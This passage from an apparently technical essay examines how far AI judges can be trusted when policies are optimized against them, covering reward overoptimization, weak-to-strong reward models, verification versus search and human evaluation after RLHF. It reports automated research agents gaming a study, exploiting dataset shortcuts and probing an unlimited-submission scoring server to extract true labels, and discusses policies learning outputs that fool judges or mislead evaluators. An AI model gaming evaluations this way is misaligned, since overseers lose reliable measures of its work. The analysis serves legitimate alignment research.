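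Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and a small calculation shows why. With a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the score and λ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model produces one particular bad output with probability one in a million, and the judge wrongly scores it 20λ but correctly scores everything else 0. The average error over the model's outputs is then only 0.00002λ. But exp(20) is about 485 million, so the bad output's weight rises to 485, against about 1 for everything else together, and the optimized policy produces it 99.8% of the time.

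A stronger penalty would prevent this. If λ were twice as large, the same mistake would equal only 10 times the new λ, and the bad output would make up about 2% of the policy's outputs. But the developer has to choose λ without knowing how large the judge's worst mistake is.

### Texts that look right and texts that are right

In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader argued that bad outputs that look good vastly outnumber good ones. The reader's example was the set of all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good proposals for aligning AI. To actually be good, a document must meet a further, complicated requirement. In a space with so many dimensions, each such requirement exponentially reduces the number of documents that qualify, so only an exponentially small fraction of the proposals that look good are good.

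Another commenter illustrated the idea with numbers. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 are correct. A promising string picked at random then has a one in 2^100 chance of being correct, or about one in 10^30.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a reviewer can be very accurate and still be unreliable. This reviewer wrongly accepts about one in 2^9,800 random strings and about one in 2^800 random pieces of coherent English, so no test on such samples could tell it from a perfect judge. Nearly everything it accepts is still wrong, because correct proposals are rarer than these mistakes. The commenter describes the shortfall as 100 bits of selection towards truth, which have to come from how the system produces its proposals because selecting harder for appearance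 can't provide them.

More careful review reduces the number of persuasive texts. One estimate in the thread is 2^300 in a training loop, 2^200 if a leading researcher studies the proposal for a month, and 2^150 if the researcher takes five years. On those numbers, a random proposal that still persuades the researcher after five years has only about a one in 10^15 chance of being correct.

The most direct objection was that the counting argument proves too much, since it applies just as easily to human authors. If it were a good guide, almost everything that people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong. The objector thought this "kind of true and kind of not true" and suggested thinking instead about delegating the work to sociopathic humans, who would care only about approval. The argument's conclusion also stays the same however good the evaluator is, until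 the evaluator is almost perfect. The objector found that implausible, holding that whether delegating alignment work is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. Fooling the reviewer is obviously easier in a short evaluation, but the objector expected doing good work to rapidly become easier in a long one, with well-informed critics looking for holes. The argument's proponent agreed that they had found the crux of their disagreement.

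The objection seems right about policies that resemble human authors. The counting argument gives every text the same weight, but no policy produces all texts equally often, and *q*, *t* and *f* in the formula at the start of this section describe what the policy actually produces. A policy that imitates researchers starts with roughly their mix of good work and honest mistakes, which several people in the thread gave as a reason to prefer imitation to training on reviewers' approval. Suppose such a policy writes a persuasive but worthless proposal, of a kind no researcher would write, once in a million attempts. Best-of-100 then returns one at most once in 10,000 tasks. The counting argument has more force when training pushes the policy hard towards approval, because the policy's output then depends less on what it originally tended to write and more on how many ways there are to earn approval.

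The counting argument's author replied that, unlike the judge, people who write a proposal know how they arrived at it, so they can trust the process as well as the result. They can also partly show that process to others, and it is harder for a person to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. The commenter doubted that this would work with an AI whose way of thinking may differ greatly from ours.

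Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to distinguish good proposals from ones that only look good. He wrote that reward modelling should in principle be enough to align a first system for alignment research if people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. He thought it unlikely that they could, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about the weaker claim that, with AI assistance, people can evaluate proposals better than they can write them.

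The evaluator's ability also varies with the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods, and suggests doing a lot of it to help automate the rest, which is more conceptual. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks, so automated research would contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. Systematic flaws raise the false-acceptance rate more than random ones do. If ten reviewers each miss a tenth of the errors independently, hardly any error gets past all ten, but if they all miss the same errors, the other nine add almost nothing to the first.

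### Judges on unfamiliar datasets

Experiments can at least show whether a judge stays accurate when the dataset changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. They used no examples from the test datasets to train or adjust the reward models. The weak supervisors had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

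They measured how many percentage points the student gained over its weak supervisor, first on new items from the dataset it was trained on and then on the other datasets. With plain training on weak labels, a Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gained 1.48 points on new items from that dataset but only 0.52 on the RAIL dataset. Another student, trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with Burns and colleagues' extra loss term, had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1,537.5% on new items from that dataset but scored 0.39 points below its weak supervisor on Anthropic's data.

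A PGR above 1,500% mainly reflects how small the gap was between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model. If the ceiling model beats the supervisor by only 0.08 points and the student gains 1.23, the PGR is 1.23/0.08, or about 1,540%. We can therefore learn little about weak supervision from some of these comparisons, since the supervisor was already about as good as a strong model trained on true labels.

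Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to one dataset. Their remedy adds a term to the loss that penalizes the student for moving these representations away from those of the pretrained model:

$$L = L_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda \,\lVert H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{pretrained}} \rVert^2$$

Here *H* is the model's internal activations on the two replies, averaged over their length, and λ now sets the strength of this new term. With training on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, the remedy raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

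But it didn't make transfer reliable. A Qwen student trained with it on the HelpSteer3 dataset gained 0.33 points on that dataset and 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.61 points below its weak supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A developer could not have predicted from the student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 which of the two unfamiliar datasets it could handle. Another method, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak one chooses the label, produced a Llama student that gained 9.95 and 6.25 points on the two unfamiliar datasets but lost 15.67 on the dataset it was trained on.

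Some of these differences may come from the people who made the labels. The datasets differ in their prompts and reply styles, but also in their instructions to raters and the raters' preferences. If one dataset's raters liked long answers and another's liked short ones, no judge could agree with both, and a lower score on the second would not mean the judge had failed to recognize quality. This makes it harder to tell why a judge scores lower, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to use the judge, because deployment also brings new prompts and new ideas of what a good answer is.

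### Shortcuts in the tests

Wen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers at Anthropic had a more encouraging result. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they found a method that reached 0.97. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The test included replies from two datasets not used in training, so the 0.97 already reflects some transfer to new data.

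The researchers next applied two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences to judging mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic reports that the better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice what the human-tuned methods had reached. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

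Wen and colleagues report that a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave a gain of 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own leanings, and it had scored 0.78 on chat preferences. On the production data, those leanings were too slight to correct much. The researchers suspect that they asked the model in too simple a way, since they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. This was only one trial of one method, but so far the large gains have come from small models and public datasets.

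The agents also found ways to score well without learning to judge. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the coding data, agents grouped the solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had tried to prevent this sort of guessing by balancing right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, and had mixed solutions from many models so that no model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. Some agents also wrote tests and ran the code.

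Other agents exploited the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. An agent could change its answer on one item, see whether the PGR rose or fell, and learn the true label. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries, and warns that automated research needs evaluations the agents can't tamper with and people to inspect the methods.

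In effect, the agents searched for whatever the scoring server would rate highly, and the server was a fixed judge with errors they could find. The shortcuts in the datasets are a bigger problem for the classification argument than the tampering, because the usual check did not catch them. Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test sets meant to be different, such as problems from a mathematics competition and harder programming tasks. A developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the judge had learned to recognize correct work in general.

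Such a judge could fail quickly once a policy trained against it. If the judge treats the most common answer as correct, it will accept a wrong answer that the policy learns to repeat. If it has learned which models tend to write correct code, that knowledge won't help it tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they all come from the same policy. Accuracy on existing answers may not reveal either fault.

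One of the human-tuned baselines used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. But in all the tests described here, Le and colleagues and Wen and colleagues measured success by correct verdicts on existing answers, and neither group optimized a policy against the resulting judge.

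## Why recognizing an acceptable output does not find one

Suppose now that the judge is perfect and makes none of the mistakes described so far. The policy still has to produce something for it to accept. If each draw is acceptable with probability *p*, a user who draws until the judge accepts always makes one draw and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. The average number of draws *N* therefore satisfies

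$$N = 1 + (1-p)N, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.1, finding an acceptable output takes ten draws on average, and 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With *p* at one in a million, it takes a million draws on average, and about three million for a 95% chance. A program that needs one second per output would take about 12 days to judge a million outputs. A person who needs ten minutes per output would have to work full time for about 80 years.

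Probabilities this small are easy to reach with long outputs. If a proof has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, the whole proof is right about once in a million attempts.

### Training when the judge accepts nothing

Training the policy on the verdicts can be much cheaper than filtering, because *p* rises as the policy learns. But the policy needs some accepted outputs to learn from. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

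$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts one answer out of 16, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and the others have −0.26. If it rejects all 16, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy. If each answer has a probability *p* = 0.1 of being accepted, 81% of groups contain at least one accepted answer, but if *p* is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 does.

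*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, describes a bug-free run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model couldn't do the task at all, so every answer in every group was wrong.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting probability matters. They trained Alibaba's openly available Qwen models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact words.

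| Model | Chance of the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

The largest model learned nothing from the reward. When the researchers first finetuned it on examples that included the quotation, its chance of producing the quotation before reward training rose to 42.8%, and the same reward then raised it to 100%. So the model could produce the quotation, but without those examples it never did so by chance.

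Easier tasks can sometimes get training started. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model graphs with ten branches from a centre, each ten points long, and asked for the path to a given endpoint. The model never found it, and training on a binary reward did not help. After they mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five points, the model learned the harder task too, with the same algorithm and kind of reward.

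But the choice of easier tasks mattered. With two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, while with five branches of two points it learned to look the answer up directly. Neither habit helped with ten branches of ten points. Someone who wants a proof of an open conjecture may not know which easier problems would teach the right habits.

### Judging unfinished outputs

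Search takes far fewer queries when the judge can assess unfinished outputs. Suppose that exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) strings of 40 zeros and ones is acceptable, and that the policy is equally likely to produce any of them. With a judge that assesses only complete strings, trying them without repeats takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ queries on average. Drawing them independently from the policy takes twice as many, because some draws repeat earlier ones.

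Now suppose the judge can tell whether a given beginning, or prefix, has an acceptable completion. The first query is about the prefix 0. If the judge accepts it, the first digit is 0, and otherwise it must be 1. The second digit is found in the same way, and after 40 queries the string is complete. Each further digit doubles the number of strings to search if the judge can assess only complete strings, but adds only one query if it can assess prefixes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this in which the policy proposes each digit at random. A string of *D* digits then takes 2*D* proposals on average, or 80 for 40 digits.

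In some problems, one can build a judge of prefixes out of a judge that only decides whether a solution exists. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not A or not C) and (not B or C)

This formula is satisfiable. To find a solution, one fixes the variables one at a time and asks whether what remains is still satisfiable:

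| Choice so far | What remains of the formula | Satisfiable? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | C and (not C) and (not B or C) | No | A must be false |
| A false, B true | C | Yes | B can be true |
| A false, B true, C true | Nothing left to satisfy | Yes | Finished |

Three queries replace a search through up to eight combinations, and with 40 variables, 40 queries replace a search through up to 2⁴⁰. The method works because fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula, which the same judge can assess. Computer scientists call this reducing search (finding a solution) to decision (finding out whether there is one).

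### Problems without this shortcut

SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. For all NP-complete problems, search reduces to decision: a program that quickly decides whether a solution exists can be used to find one quickly when it does.

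That doesn't make them easy, because the reduction needs a judge that can decide whether a solution exists. By definition, every NP problem has a judge that can check a finished solution. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no quick method can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem with only that kind of judge. Botta and colleagues give the example of choosing numbers from a list that add up exactly to a given total. Anyone can check a choice by adding up the numbers, but finding one that works is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

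The shortcut may also fail even with a perfect judge of whether a solution exists. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) proves that search does not reduce to decision for some problem in NP, provided that deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time are unequal. Double-exponential time allows a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of length *n*. The assumption is that, within this time, a machine that can guess a solution and then check it (nondeterministic) can solve some problems that a machine without guessing (deterministic) cannot. Nobody has proved this assumption, and it implies P ≠ NP. The paper leaves open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

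They suggest a natural candidate from number theory. The number 23 is a square modulo 77, because 10² = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Suppose a judge could instantly tell which numbers are squares modulo a large *N*. Nobody knows a quick way to use these verdicts to find the square roots, or to factor *N*, which would also give the roots.

These results concern the hardest instances, and the problem in the theorem is artificial. But formal versions of real work are often NP-complete, such as deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length. A judge that could tell whether an unfinished proof can be completed within that length would make the search quick, but it would have to solve an NP-complete problem for each unfinished proof it judged.

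Judging finished outputs is therefore a different ability from judging unfinished ones. A mathematician who can check every line of a finished 300-page proof may not be able to tell whether the first 20 pages of someone else's attempt will lead to a proof. The language datasets of Burns and colleagues contained only finished answers, so a judge's high accuracy on them is little evidence that it could guide a search.

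### Value functions and step-level judges

Judging whether each prefix can still lead to an acceptable output is enough to find one, but it doesn't reproduce the filtered policy *p\** described earlier. Suppose a policy generates three binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely at each step, and every string except 111 is acceptable. The judge intervenes only after 11, where it rejects a 1 and leaves 0 as the only option. The string 110 therefore comes up a quarter of the time and each of the other six acceptable strings an eighth of the time, whereas filtering would make all seven equally likely.

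A value function removes this bias by giving a probability instead of a yes or no. For a prefix *y₁…y_h*, it is the chance that the original policy, continuing from there, ends with an acceptable output:

$$V(x, y_{1:h}) = P_\pi\big(v(x,y)=1 \mid y_{1:h}\big)$$

At each step, the sampler draws the next piece with probability proportional to the policy's probability times *V*. In the example, *V* is 1 for strings beginning with 0 and 3/4 for strings beginning with 1. So 4/7 of the outputs begin with 0, which matches the share of acceptable strings that do (four of seven). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this can take exponentially less computation than filtering whole outputs.

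They also point out that the true value function is usually intractable to compute, so developers train a model to estimate it from sample continuations. Small errors in the estimate can compound over a long output. In one of their examples, the judge rates each choice accurately but one step late, so it can't help with the current choice, and the outputs are no better than the unguided policy's. Their remedy is to let the procedure erase recent steps, so that a late warning is still useful.

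Another kind of judge, the process reward model, scores each step of the policy's reasoning, often for whether the step looks correct. Results with these models have been mixed, but Clay and colleagues show that such scores can help a lot. They trained a Qwen model on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A reward for the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. A reward that also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

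The researchers knew the solution to that problem and built the step-level judge from it. The experiment shows that a good step-level judge can guide a model to answers it rarely finds, but it doesn't show how to build such a judge for an unsolved problem. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it still learned some of the intermediate results from the step-level reward, but it never reached the answer.

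Prakash and Buvanesh tried two step-level methods that don't need a known solution. Both score a step by having a model continue from before and after it, then comparing how often the continuations succeed. On the graphs with ten branches, no continuation ever succeeded, so every step scored zero. They then took the continuations from models that could already solve 65% or 85% of these graphs. About half or more of the steps now had a nonzero score, but the policy still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters.

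*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from verdicts on whole outputs is statistically no harder than learning from verdicts on steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This seems to favour outcome-only rewards, but the theorem is about how much data the learner needs, and it assumes that the data cover good behaviour well enough. A policy that has never produced an acceptable output doesn't supply such data.

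Partial credit can also come from grading finished work on a finer scale. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems. Its success rate on a single attempt fell from 21.1% to 9.2% when it was rewarded only for passing every test, but rose to 25.7% when the reward was the share of tests passed. The drop is surprising because a missing reward signal should leave the model unchanged, so sparse rewards may not be the whole explanation. Still, two reward schemes that agree on which programs are acceptable can produce very different training results.

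### How likely good outputs already are

The best reply to this problem is that the search starts from a pretrained model, not from random strings. Pretraining has already made sensible programs and proofs far more likely than nonsense, so the judge only has to draw out what the policy can already do. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls good coverage by the pretrained model, meaning that it gives good answers a reasonable probability, a central premise of later training.

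*The Coverage Principle* (2025) quantifies this for best-of-*n*. Suppose a policy does the task well, and its answers are almost never more than *M* times as likely under that policy as under the pretrained model. Then 2*M* log(1/ε) draws from the pretrained model are enough to come within about ε of the policy's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 921 draws. The paper also proves that without such coverage, best-of-*n* falls short for some binary reward. The defence therefore depends on how large *M* is for the work in question, which has to be measured.

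The usual measurement draws *k* outputs per problem and counts the problems with at least one correct output. With *p* varying from problem to problem, the expected share, called pass@*k*, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]$$

In early tests, models solved more problems when given more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepSeek coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On many tasks, the share of problems solved grew by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples doubled.

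The chance of success varies widely between problems. If every issue had the average 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that when many problems have a very small *p*, the unsolved share falls towards the share the model can never solve, and the gap between the two shrinks as a power law, *k*^(−α). With α = 0.3, for example, halving the gap takes ten times as many samples.

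Some tests make coverage look better than it is. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen drew 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The 70-billion-parameter model had at least one correct answer for 82.8% of the questions, up from 42.9% with one draw. But the smaller 8-billion-parameter model reached 95.2%. The questions are multiple choice, so a model whose answers vary more will eventually pick the right one by luck.

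Guessing rarely works on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. It solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% in at least one of the 32. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. The researcher then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

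This doesn't prove that those ten problems were impossible for GPT-5. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and there is an 88% chance that 132 attempts all fail. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem don't determine the success rate with more attempts, however many problems the test contains. A better model can also solve problems that earlier ones didn't. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, versions of GPT-5.4 solved two problems in the hardest tier that no model had solved in any earlier run, one of them apparently with help from a 2011 preprint.

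Training can also reduce coverage. In Bagirov and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the share of tests passed improved single attempts but lowered the chance of at least one correct program in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. With the all-or-nothing reward, that chance fell to 22.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that coverage measured before training will remain afterward.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes closest to a test of a very strong policy with a perfect judge. The benchmark has 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a solution counts only if Lean accepts the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the official run, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. With further attempts, some on larger budgets, it solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

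Of those five problems, Astra solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, and each of the other three in at least a third of attempts. It solved none of the remaining problems in a total of 172 attempts. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance is probably below 2%. But most of these problems had only two to five attempts each, so Astra might well solve some of them with a few more.

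Some failures may also come from the judge's requirements. Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but requiring Lean can make acceptable outputs much rarer.

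## What happens when a policy is optimized against a fixed judge

When good outputs are rare, a developer has to draw many outputs or train the policy until good ones become common. Both methods favour whatever the judge scores highly, and real judges make mistakes. One can write the judge's score for an output as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so selecting for high scores selects for both quality and overrating. The effect on true quality depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

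### Noise, rare flaws and flaws a policy can learn

Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noisy judge adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score above the mean is then real quality. In general, the real share is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

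Noise of this sort makes selection less efficient, but true quality still rises with the score, however hard one selects.

Now suppose a judge scores every output correctly except one in 10,000. Those outputs have average quality (0), but the judge scores them 10. The table shows the average true quality of the output that best-of-n returns.

| Draws (*n*) | Perfect judge | Noisy judge | Judge with a rare flaw |
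|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

Which judge is better depends on how many outputs it chooses from. On a test of a few hundred outputs, the flawed judge would probably look perfect and the noisy one mediocre. But with 100,000 draws, the flawed judge will almost certainly select an output it overrates, leaving the user no better off than with a single random draw.

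A policy can also learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. If each reinforcement learning update doubles the chance of an output that exploits a flaw in the judge, about twenty updates raise that chance from one in a million to near certainty. A capable policy may also infer what the judge checks and write an output that passes, without first finding one by chance.

### The gold-judge experiment

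Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed the true quality of a huge number of outputs, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They defined true quality as the score from this "gold" judge.

The gold judge compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how that model and the gold judge scored the policy's answers.

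They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy *π₀*:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

For best-of-n, one can calculate the divergence without running anything. Rank all the policy's outputs by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank *u* of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere in between, while the rank of the best of *n* draws has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, then

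$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality over the starting policy followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. Take invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-n:

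| Draws (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2 and falls back to its starting level at *d* = 4. The small judge's score typically rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score seems to see steady progress.

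With these values, best-of-n is fairly safe, since few people will draw 24 million answers to one question. Reinforcement learning can move a policy a large distance much more easily, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. It also needs more distance to reach its peak, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they plotted true quality against the small judge's score.

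The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the *b* term, which eventually lowers quality, to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

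Larger judges had a smaller *b*, so a policy could be optimized further against them before its quality fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two judges' scores was about the same. This is mildly encouraging for supervising a strong policy with a weak judge, though the experiment covered only two policy sizes.

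The researchers also suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. This is the paper's best support for the classification argument. If it held in general, a developer could tell from an ordinary test how much optimization against a judge is safe. But all the judges belonged to one family of models and learned from the gold judge's labels. A judge trained on a weak model's labels could have the same loss but quite different errors.

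Gao and colleagues warn that their gold judge stands in for human ratings, so the experiment leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people actually want. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the formulas might not hold for policies that can.

### Later tests of the formulas

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Correcting for length bias, the most familiar flaw of such judges, did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward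 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall of quality as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It also warns that a judge with better reasoning isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

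$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument assumes a large collection of possible answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that knows nothing about the qualities gains nothing on average. For any positive number *t*, a policy at divergence *K* from that uninformed policy gains at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2. Choosing *t* to minimize this bound gives σ√(2*K*), which explains why quality at first rises in proportion to *d*.

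The second limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and in this model they give no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of 2*M* answers, which gains about σ√(2 log 2*M*). Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization adds nothing. The achievable gain also grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the gain by about 41%.

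Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained judge, they found the number of draws, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. For the smallest judge, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained only 80.3%. The results therefore support rapidly diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula, although √(log *M*) fit the larger judges significantly better than log *M* did.

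The researchers selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training one, and they used no human labels. Their theory mostly ignores a reward model's ability to generalize to answers outside its data, making only a crude allowance for how much different prompts have in common. The classification argument depends on that ability, so the rule can't show how much a judge that generalizes well would add.

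### Human verdicts before and after training

In all these experiments, a model stands in for the human. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a policy's outputs from before and after training.

In one task, the policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. An evaluator, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote short programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

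The researchers trained the policies on automated rewards rather than on these evaluators' verdicts. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the policy earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the human verdicts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

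| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
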